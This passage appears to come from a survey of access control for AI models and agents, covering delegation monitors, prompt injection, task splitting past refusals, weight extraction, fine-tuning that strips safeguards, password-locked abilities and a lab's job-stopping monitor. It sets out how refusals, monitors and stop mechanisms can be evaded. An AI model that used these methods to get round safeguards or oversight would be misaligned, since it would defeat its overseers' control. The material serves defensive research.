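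The evaluator should therefore assume a hostile model when calculating what the second agent could obtain. The model's training still helps by making a leak less likely, but it does not reduce the maximum that agent could obtain.

### Forwarders that come with proofs

*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) proves guarantees for several common capability patterns, including the "caretaker", a forwarder that can be switched off. The proof checker Coq verified the proofs.

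Their simplest example is a wrapper that lets other code read a memory location but not change it. A program stores the number 2 in a private location and gives untrusted code only the wrapper. Their theorem, called robust safety, guarantees that the program will always find 2 there, whatever the untrusted code does. The proof requires that anything the wrapper returns be safe to share. If the location contained a reference to a second location that anyone could write to, permission to read the first would also give the untrusted code authority to change the second.

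With the caretaker, trusted code can turn access off, break its own rules, and restore them before turning access back on. In the example, the rule is that a location holds an even number. The trusted code turns access off, writes 1, then 0, and turns access on again. The proof shows that untrusted code can never read the 1.

They also verified the "membrane", which wraps everything that crosses between trusted and untrusted code in either direction. It looks inside pairs and functions, so a private reference cannot escape as part of a larger value. Google's Caja used the same pattern to run untrusted JavaScript on web pages.

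The proofs are for a small idealised language, and a real system also depends on its compiler and hardware. But the proofs assume almost nothing about the untrusted code, so a model could have written it under an attacker's influence. This suggests treating the model as untrusted and having a small verified program control what it can reach.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor for agents that delegate, published in October. It has no machine-checked proof, but it makes the same division between an untrusted model and a small trusted program. Trusted software called an adapter turns the user's task into a first grant, and agents can pass on only narrower ones. Each grant has seven parts:

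G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

These are the holder, the purpose, the labels of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, the remaining delegation depth, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the organising agent gives the formatting to a second agent:

| Part of the grant | Organising agent | Formatting agent |
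|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Summarise the contract | Format the contract summary |
| **Data labels** | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| **Operations** | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| **Destinations** | Reply to the user, internal storage | Reply to the user |

If the new grant's parts carry a prime, the attenuation rule is:

p′ within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d

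DelegateGuard rejects any grant that breaks this rule, or whose parent is revoked or has no depth left. An agent can therefore narrow data and destinations as it delegates, which AgentCap's tokens do not allow. Before each action, the monitor checks that the right agent is acting, that the purpose, labels, operation and destination fall within its grant, and that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. If a hidden clause in the contract tells the formatting agent to send the text to an outside web address, the monitor blocks the action because the address is not among the destinations in the agent's grant.

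Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office tasks, three places to hide an instruction, and three aims: sending data outside, creating a helper with wider access, and acting after the user has cancelled. In a scripted test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Every attack attempted something outside its grant, so the result mainly shows that the code enforces its rules.

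Two small open models then chose the actions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals, which shows that the monitor works even when the model almost always follows the injected instructions. The figures don't measure how often a modern agent would propose such actions, because current frontier models resist far more injections than these two.

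In a longer test, agents running on Qwen talked to each other, saw the monitor's refusals and could try again once. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and all 45 legitimate runs succeeded. The attacked runs were split evenly across five tasks, and the nine that leaked were all of the code-review runs.

The monitor also depends on the adapter. When the researchers added one outside web address to the first grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 scripted attacks succeeded, and DelegateGuard blocked only the attacks that acted after cancellation. Most other mistakes did not have this effect. Extra labels or an unneeded operation made no difference, while a missing permission to transmit blocked all the legitimate work. Reviewers should therefore check a grant's destinations most carefully.

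### How a secret leaves by a permitted channel

In the code-review task, an agent knew about a security flaw that was still under embargo, and its job was to post review comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that no monitor of this type can stop such a leak if it ignores the content and length of messages. The proof takes five steps:

1. Choose a destination that the agent's grant permits and outsiders can see, such as public review comments.
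2. Let the agent post a harmless comment. The monitor checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and allows it.
3. Replace the text of the comment with the secret, and leave everything the monitor checks as it was.
4. The monitor now has exactly the same information as before, so it must make the same decision and allow the comment.
5. An outsider reads the secret.

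The third step assumes that the labels stay the same. They do if the agent reports its own labels, as in some of the researchers' attacks, or if a useful comment has to carry the same label as the secret. If trusted software labelled everything correctly and the grant kept embargoed material out of public comments, the monitor could refuse the second comment. But then a reviewer who needs to discuss the flaw could not post anything about it.

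Tests with an adversary that stayed within its granted authority confirmed the limit. Three of the 26 attacks leaked data past DelegateGuard, all through review comments, and a plain list of allowed tools and destinations failed to stop the same three. In three more tasks with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, none succeeded.

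DelegateGuard blocked ten other attacks that the plain list let through. In five of them an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that tracking data labels does not by itself record who holds a grant, whether a delegated grant is narrower than its parent, or whether someone has revoked a grant further up the chain.

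A grantor can sometimes avoid the problem by never giving the same agent both a secret and a public channel. The agent that reads the embargoed report could write to an internal file, and a person could decide what to post. But this works only if no other agent will carry the text from the file to the public page, which again depends on what authority the other agents have.

### Forbidden tasks made of permitted parts

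People can also get harmful results by combining models that each do only what they are allowed to. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by trying to get working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused to write it, and Llama 2 70B was willing but rarely able. They then had Claude write sound, harmless code and Llama add the flaw. This succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone.

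Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using biology questions that safe models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into innocent-looking ones and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered about 50% correctly.

Agents with tools are also vulnerable to harmful tasks that are split into parts. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, such as tampering with audit records. Six of the agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given each task whole. When given the same tasks in parts, with no memory of earlier parts, these agents refused only 5.5% to 16.6%. Splitting the tasks raised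 their rate of completing the whole harmful task from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes with the tools.

Narrow tokens do little against task splitting if the person doing it has a valid token for every part. They help only when the tokens together don't grant all the access the task needs. For example, if an employee's agents can read the audit records but not write to them, the employee cannot have the records altered, however many steps the task is split into, unless some other program will make the change for them.

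The same thing can happen with no attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an insurer that must send any account with three or more material exceptions to a more senior underwriter. Several programs each examine an exception and reasonably judge that it does not count. None of them has permission to decide who handles the account, but together their judgments bring the number of exceptions below three, so the account never reaches the senior underwriter.

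### What content checks add and what they cost

Proposition 1 leaves two options for a public channel: close it or examine what goes through it. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. These are the results for complete tasks run by scripted agents:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
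| **None** | 73% | 100% |
| **List of allowed destinations** | 20% | 100% |
| **Data labels** | 20% | 100% |
| **DelegateGuard** | 20% | 100% |
| **Content monitor** | 0% | 20% |

The content monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. Those four involved sending confidential material to someone entitled to it, and the monitor blocked them because it could detect the material but could not check the recipient's authorisation.

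A check with that information can be much less disruptive. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents in which each contributes a harmless fragment of a protected record. For example, one agent might supply "12" and another "34", and a third would join them into the access code 1234. When the paper's system, FlowReview, checked each fragment separately, it permitted 413 of 480 forbidden actions. When it checked the fragments together against the policy for that record, it permitted none. The agents completed 459 of 480 required legitimate uses in both cases.

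Zhang and colleagues also tried blocking by type of content. This withheld most forbidden values but never blocked a forbidden use while completing the permitted one, because two records of the same type can have different permissions. Identifying the exact record and enforcing its policy in ordinary software did both about 99% of the time.

FlowReview needs a description of the protected records in advance and must be able to trace where each fragment came from. When the researchers spread a record across as many agents as possible, FlowReview failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every fragment was available, and those actions went ahead unchecked. Blocking all unidentified actions would have stopped them, but it would also have stopped legitimate work. Forbidden purposes are even harder to list than protected records, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*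 (2026) argues that nobody can specify all harmful intentions to a monitor beforehand.

Looking at a user's past requests can catch some split tasks without such a list. When Brown and colleagues had a detector judge a user's most suspicious requests together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. But attackers who mixed in many innocent requests caused more false alarms. The method also assumes that the developer can trace requests to one user, but the companies that copied Claude used thousands of accounts.

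Keeping a running total takes less work when the limit is a simple quantity. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but too many together exceeded what the user had consented to. The agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose still allowed 20 violations, while one that added up the disclosures allowed none and blocked no legitimate runs.

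Some leaks can be detected only by comparing runs. Suppose the scheduling assistant offers 10 o'clock when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is fine by itself, but together they show that the choice depends on the secret. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time must either miss all such leaks or sometimes raise a false alarm. Nine language models acting as judges almost never objected to the individual steps. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the leak every time.

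None of the six existing defences they examined, which include CaMeL and FIDES, compares runs in this way. But a narrower permission can prevent the leak without detecting it. If the assistant's calendar token lets it see only "free" or "busy", the reason for an appointment cannot influence which time it offers, unless it gets the reason from another program. However, the assistant also can't use the reason to help its user, for instance by leaving extra time to travel to the interview.

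## Whether a model can be divided into parts that are granted separately

A calendar token can be limited to "free" or "busy" because the calendar stores the reason for each appointment separately. Capability theory assumes that every resource is encapsulated in this way, so the holder of a capability gets only what the resource's interface offers. A language model fits this assumption badly because it does not store information about virology, for example, separately from other information, and some of its interfaces reveal or change its internals.

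### One right covers every use

The evaluator's token in the earlier example allows 200,000 calls to one version of a model. It limits who may call the model, how often and through which interface, but not which of the model's abilities the calls use, so the same token covers a request for a poem and a question about making a virus more dangerous.

Developers already vet users for security work because a request's content does not reveal its purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) recommends verifying users for risky subjects in general, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to limit a single ability to vetted users. A developer can run one version of a model with the risky ability and one without, and give only vetted users access to the first. Or it can offer the full version widely and check a user's permission only when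 a request draws on the ability.

The first option suits capabilities better because a token can name a version of a model just as it names a file. The second option needs software that recognises the ability however a request is worded, even when a question is split into harmless-looking parts. But the first option is expensive, because the surest way to make a version that lacks an ability is to leave the subject out of its training data, so five versions would need five training runs.

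### What an interface gives away

Output probabilities once exposed part of the weights of commercial models. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of h activations by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token:

z = W × (final activations)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts someone sends. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected scores for random prompts and counted the directions. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped growing at 2,048, which is the model's h. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

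No commercial interface returned every score, but OpenAI's showed the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. That was enough to work out the remaining scores. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

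Providers now differ in what their interfaces reveal. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), Anthropic's returns no output probabilities and Gemini's returns the top 20. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's still let customers adjust scores in 2025. That paper studies how to work out a hidden prompt from the probabilities, so revealing them can expose a customer's text as well as the developer's weights.

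Even a much tighter interface reveals something about a model's architecture. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only the probability of each token the model produced and its response time. Its estimates of h were off by 23% on average across 32 open models, and its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters. For models of that size, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $2 million at $10 per million tokens. A limit of 200,000 calls would prevent it.

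These leaks are small compared with what ordinary replies reveal. Someone who trains another model on enough replies can copy the ability without learning the weights, as the companies behind the false Claude accounts tried to do. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copying, for less than $300, commercial models that turn text into numbers for search. Safeguards on individual replies do not fully prevent this copying. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking replies made them more able to help with harmful tasks.

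A developer can hide a program's code behind an interface, but anyone allowed to use the program can still observe its behaviour. This matters more for a model than for conventional software, because a model's behaviour is most of its value and copying it takes far less skill than rewriting a conventional program.

### Fine-tuning is a right to change the model

A customer who may fine-tune a model can teach it a company's style or terminology, but can also use that permission to remove safety training, as Zhan and colleagues did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

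That model is old, but later research has not found a lasting remedy. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that training on fewer than 100 examples can undo the effects of techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

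A token that permits fine-tuning is therefore powerful. If a developer has withheld an ability only by training the model to refuse, anyone with broad permission to fine-tune the model may be able to restore it.

### A module for each data owner

Some researchers have tried to build models whose parts really are separate. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, divided a model according to who owned its training data. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. It works as follows:

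1. The researchers train a public model with seven billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's expert networks and trains the copy on private data, alongside the unchanged originals. Because every module learns to work with the same originals, the modules can also work with each other.
3. Each owner adds a list of numbers that represents its data, so that the router can tell when to use its module.
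4. Whoever runs the combined model can include or leave out any module without further training.

The owners share their modules but not their data. With seven simulated owners, the average score across 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Without the news module, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

Removing a FlexOlmo module removes its owner's data, but not necessarily the ability that the data supported. The public model alone scored 76.0 at writing news, not far below the full model's 80.7, but only 8.2 in mathematics, against 48.5. Modules are therefore a good way to control who can use an owner's data. A hospital, for instance, could let only its own doctors use the module trained on its records. Modules are a less reliable way to control access to a dangerous ability, because the model may also have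 learned it from somebody else's data.

A module can also leak the data it was trained on. Given the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents, the full model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. The public model, which was not trained on them, reproduced 0.1%.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

In ordinary training, each example slightly adjusts weights throughout the model. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs the adjustments from examples on a chosen subject into a reserved set of weights that the developer can later delete.

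Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried an improved version on biology, using a model with 254 million parameters and the text of English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer and handled articles in three ways:

- **Articles labelled as biology** adjusted only the reserved weights.
- **A tenth of the other articles** went through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
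- **The remaining articles** adjusted all the weights.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights have specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly adjusts those weights too. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as it would normally learn from 965,000 tokens. The method also slowed learning, and on Wikipedia it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

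Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, beside a large core that is always on. They used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. If x is what enters a layer, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, the layer computes:

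E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 combinations from a single training run, and turning on several modules together did not make any of them worse. A token could list the modules its holder may use, and the server could set the switches for each request, so permission to query the model would no longer give access to every ability.

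GRAM's results held as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models lost more of a removed ability. But Roland and colleagues do not know whether this continues in frontier models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also concede that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a weapon, so giving a vaccine researcher access to a model's virology abilities would also provide knowledge useful for making a weapon.

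The newest work, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), applies the idea to unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. When the training software detects such behaviour, it blocks the adjustment to the weights the developer will keep and doubles the adjustment to the removable ones.

### Abilities behind a lock

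A simpler approach is to leave an ability in the model and lock it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They built these locks to test methods for finding hidden abilities, but others have proposed similar ones for access control. A password in a prompt can leak like any other token in the prompt.

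*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) is meant to let companies sell features such as mathematics or database queries separately, without using passwords. The company's server identifies the customer and, for each feature the customer has not bought, attaches a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse to use that feature. The model refused to use locked features every time, and its performance on unlocked features fell by less than 7%. This is an access list enforced by training, and the underlying model keeps all its abilities.

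*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to lock a private ability in a model whose weights anyone can download. The secret key is a list of weights to swap between layers, covering about 5% of the model. The downloaded model works normally but lacks the private ability. Applying the key rearranges the same weights into a second model that has it.

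The researchers first train both arrangements on public text. They then train only the swappable weights on private material, using the keyed arrangement, and penalise any change in the public arrangement's behaviour. A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish this way but could use it only with the key, which is about 13 kilobytes. A smaller model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and none without it.

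They also built a model with three keys, in which each higher tier uses all the keys below it. Someone with all three could pass on only the first, which is a form of attenuation. But these keys are closer to the door keys that Miller and colleagues describe than to object capabilities.

### Trying to get the ability back

The methods differ most in what happens when somebody tries to recover an ability without permission.

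| Method | Attempt at recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Password in the prompt** | Fine-tuning on correct answers | One example often restored most of the ability on tasks with long answers; multiple-choice questions took a few hundred |
| **Locket** | Prompts designed to get past the refusal | Fewer than 5% succeeded |
| **Reserved weights for biology** | Further training on biology | Full recovery took 350 steps, compared with 50 after conventional unlearning |
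| **GRAM** | Brief fine-tuning on the removed subject | Performance rose from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is an unrestricted model |
| **Secret rearrangement of weights** | Fine-tuning on half of the biographies, or using part of the key | No other biographies recovered; almost nothing with up to 90% of the key |
| **FlexOlmo** | None reported | Unknown |

Passwords and Locket hide an ability that the model still has. Locket's result holds only for customers who send prompts, and He and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model. Gradient routing does better because the remaining weights learned little about the subject. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the model took 350 steps to catch up after the deletion, the same number as a model trained without any articles on biology or related subjects, so the deleted knowledge gave an attacker no advantage.

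GRAM's figures come from a tiny model trained on children's stories. A score of 0.77 means the model predicted stories on a removed topic as well as an unrestricted model does after 77% of its training. The score is high because all the stories use similar language. After the attack, a model that had never seen the topic rose from 0.78 to 0.87, almost the same as GRAM, while one that had supposedly unlearned it rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The attack was small, and Roland and colleagues expect more data or computing to produce part of the ability even in a model that never had it.

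Deleting an ability makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Someone with fine-tuning access and a good collection of virology papers can teach the model virology again. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to fail if an attacker puts the missing information in the prompt.

The secret key has the most impressive result, but the test favored it because it used invented biographies, which nobody can learn from another source. An attacker who wanted the Spanish ability could train the public arrangement on Spanish text, so the key protects private facts better than general skills. El Feghali and colleagues tried only three kinds of attack and offer no proof of security. They also found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves, though not where it moves them.

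### What evaluators gain from deeper access

The weakness of password locks is useful to evaluators. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' tests, a capable coding model imitated a model about a seventh of its size, so anyone who only queried it would have concluded that it could barely program. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions revealed most of its real ability, and training on one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked others. When the researchers had only poor solutions but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning often worked, provided the poor solutions were good enough to start from.

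Fine-tuning can still miss part of a hidden ability. Training on a weaker model's solutions brought out only some of it, which is worrying if a model can do something that no human can demonstrate. Successful fine-tuning can also be hard to interpret, because training on many examples may teach a model an ability it lacked before. An evaluator would need to compare the results with those of a model known to lack the ability.

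The right grant therefore depends on what the evaluator is testing for. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that activations from one layer are more useful than additional queries when testing for dishonesty. The case for granting fine-tuning is much stronger when testing for dangerous abilities, because queries alone show only the minimum that a model can do.

Neither evaluator needs a copy of the model. Shevlane suggested that developers let researchers run interpretability tests, which examine a model's internal workings, without handing over the model. A developer could handle fine-tuning the same way. The evaluator would send examples and test questions, and the developer's server would train a temporary copy, return the test results and delete the copy. This right would be narrower than access to an open-ended fine-tuning service, because the evaluator could not use the altered model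 for anything else.

### Which components can carry their own token

A developer that hosts a model can already issue separate tokens for most of the model's components, but some of these tokens grant more access than their names suggest.

| Component | Can it have its own token today? | What the holder may also get |
|---|---|---|
| **Query interface** | Yes, for one version, with a budget and an expiry date | Every ability of that version, and material for training a copy |
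| **Output probabilities** | Yes | The model's width, and possibly its last layer |
| **Activations** | Yes, layer by layer | Information about the weights between the layers granted |
| **Fine-tuning** | Yes, ideally for a fixed test on a temporary copy | Abilities that the safeguards were hiding |
| **Weights** | Only as a whole | Everything above, without the developer's controls |
| **Training data** | Yes, for controlled searches | Whatever the search results reveal |
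| **Connected tools** | Yes | Whatever other programs will do on request |
| **A single ability** | Only through separate versions, or in small research models | Overlapping abilities |

The developer also has to consider tokens in combination. Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer only up to an unknown transformation because they saw the scores but not the activations that produced them. An evaluator with both the output probabilities and the activations that enter the final multiplication could, with enough prompts, solve for almost all of W. Similarly, activations from two neighbouring layers are the inputs and outputs of the weights between them. Granting layer 40 alone, without output probabilities, therefore protects the model much better than granting all 40 layers.

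## Whether withdrawing access takes anything back

Revoking access stops future requests but leaves the holder with everything it has already obtained. When the evaluator's 30 days are up, the developer's server can refuse further requests for activations, but it cannot delete the activations that the evaluator copied on day 12 or the lie detector that the evaluator trained on them.

| What the evaluator has on day 30 | What revocation does to it | What the developer could have done beforehand |
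|---|---|---|
| **An unexpired token** | Stops it working, usually after a delay | Set an earlier expiry |
| **Saved replies and activations** | Nothing | Keep them on its own server and release only test results |
| **A detector or model trained on them** | Nothing | Allow fewer calls, or run the training itself |
| **Facts in an agent's notes** | Nothing | Require short runs without lasting memory |
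| **Downloaded weights** | Nothing | Host the model |
| **A sent email or payment** | Nothing | Hold such actions for an hour before they take effect |

Once access has begun, the developer can only ask for deletion, and it has no good way to verify that the evaluator has deleted every copy. The same fact may be stored in an agent's notes, a log file and a message to another agent. Banning accounts doesn't retrieve information either. When Anthropic banned a pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba kept the replies it had already collected.

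People should sometimes be able to keep what they obtained before their access was withdrawn. An evaluator who reports that a model lies, for example, needs to keep the evidence so that others can check it, and a developer that could erase that evidence could suppress findings it didn't like.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

The simplest way to revoke a token is to give it a short life and refuse to renew it. Suppose an agent makes five calls a second and the developer decides to cut it off just after issuing a token. The agent can make 5 × 900 = 4,500 more calls if the token lasts 15 minutes, but only 150 if it lasts 30 seconds. On average, the decision will come halfway through a token's life, which halves both figures.

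Fifty such agents could make up to 225,000 late calls on 15-minute tokens, more than the evaluator's whole budget of 200,000. If the server counts calls against that budget, it therefore limits the damage when revocation is slow. Neither the token lifetime nor the budget helps much if a single call can do the harm, as with a large payment.

Tokens with short lifetimes must be renewed often. Fifty agents need 4,800 renewals a day with 15-minute tokens and 144,000 with 30-second tokens. If the issuer goes down for a few minutes, every agent with a 30-second token stops working.

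Another method is a status list, on which the issuer marks the tokens it has revoked. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), an individual draft for the IETF, combines such a list with tokens that last seconds and permit a single declared action. The service checks each token against a saved copy of the list. It isn't allowed to contact the issuer while a request waits, so checks stay fast, but a revocation takes effect only when the service gets a new copy. If it refreshes the copy every minute, an agent making five calls a second can make up to 300 more calls after the revocation.

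The service must refuse a token if its copy of the list has expired. A broken list then looks much like a revocation to the agent, so Coetzee requires the service to record whether it refused a request because of a violation or because something was unavailable.

A forwarder relays each request until the grantor switches it off. It works faster than either, but it has to handle every request, and if it breaks, all access through it ends.

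| Method | How long revoked access lasts | Contact with the issuer or grantor | What happens in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short expiry** | Until the token runs out | At each renewal | Agents stop as their tokens run out |
| **Saved status list** | Until the next refresh | Only to refresh the list | Access continues until the saved list expires |
| **Forwarder** | Until the next request | At every request | Access stops at once |
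| **Central table of grants** | Until the next request | At every request | Access stops at once |

The central table records which grant came from which, so one entry can cancel a token and every token derived from it. The other methods need extra rules to do this. A status list can do it if the service looks up every token in a chain, as Coetzee requires for each token that refers to a list. Expiry can do it if no token may outlive the one it came from, because when the holder of the original token fails to renew it, the tokens derived from it expire too.

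The developer's own server already receives every request from the evaluator, so a central table adds almost no overhead. The case for short-lived tokens is stronger when several companies check tokens and none of them wants to contact the developer each time.

### Subtasks that outlive their parent

Suppose the evaluator's first agent divides its analysis into fifty subtasks and puts them in a queue, each with a token. A staff member then notices a mistake and cancels the job. The software stops the first agent, but the subtasks stay in the queue. An hour later a worker program becomes free, picks one up, finds a valid token and starts reading activations.

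This happens because cancelling a job usually means telling one program to stop. The tokens are separate objects, as in OAuth's token exchange, and that instruction doesn't change them.

In DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues close this gap by having the monitor refuse any action whose grant descends from a revoked one. The worker can still wake up, but its first request fails. Someone must remember to revoke the grant, because the prototype has no expiry dates. A deployed system would be better with both revocation and expiry dates, so that forgotten grants expire.

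Even a perfect check can block only actions that have not started. If the monitor approves a large file transfer one second before access is withdrawn, the transfer will finish unless other software can interrupt it.

### Tokens stolen from a chatbot company

Companies often take far longer to discover misuse than to revoke a token. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, which used OAuth tokens to reach customers' accounts with Salesforce and other services. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

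Google's investigators found that the thieves used the stolen tokens to take data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, Salesloft urged customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens. It did not yet mention the theft.

Twelve days passed between the first known theft of data and that warning. An agent making five calls a second could make over five million calls in that time, so it would not have mattered whether revocation took 30 seconds or 60. Short-lived tokens could still have helped, because a token stolen in the spring would have expired by August. They would not have helped if the thieves had also taken whatever Drift used to renew them.

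Revoking only Drift's Salesforce tokens was also not enough, because the thieves had used other Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. The security company Wiz advised customers to replace every token, key and password for every service connected to Drift.

An attacker can also use a stolen token to gain access that is not derived from it, and revoking the token's descendants does not remove that access. In March 2026 an attacker used a token stolen from the AI company Context.ai to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Trend Micro's timeline, which marks what each company confirmed, shows the attacker moving from there into Vercel's internal systems and listing Vercel customers' settings.

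### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI built a system to stop its own models quickly during research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central service that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), gives the sequence:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job directly.
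2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from saved copies of earlier permission checks, which also cause the delay with a status list. At five calls a second, an agent could make 175 calls in that time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

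The 35 seconds start when somebody or something decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. Control Room works by refusing model output, so a program that the model has already started, and that needs no further output, might keep running until other software stops it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, lists sandboxing among the company's safeguards, and a sandbox restricts what such a program can reach while it runs.

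Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. If it fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no model output until it returns. Cutting off output is a sensible choice for research, where an interruption wastes time and computing. In a hospital that relies on a model, stopping the model by mistake could do more harm than stopping it too slowly.

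### Two models withdrawn in an evening

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order also covered Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown late that evening, and LBC reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

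An order about foreigners also cut off every American user because, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Narrow tokens would not have solved this, because a token for querying Fable 5 does not show the user's nationality. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including each employee using a company account, before the order arrived.

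The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this knowledge from attackers, although the government may have worried about what else users could get the model to do by the same method.

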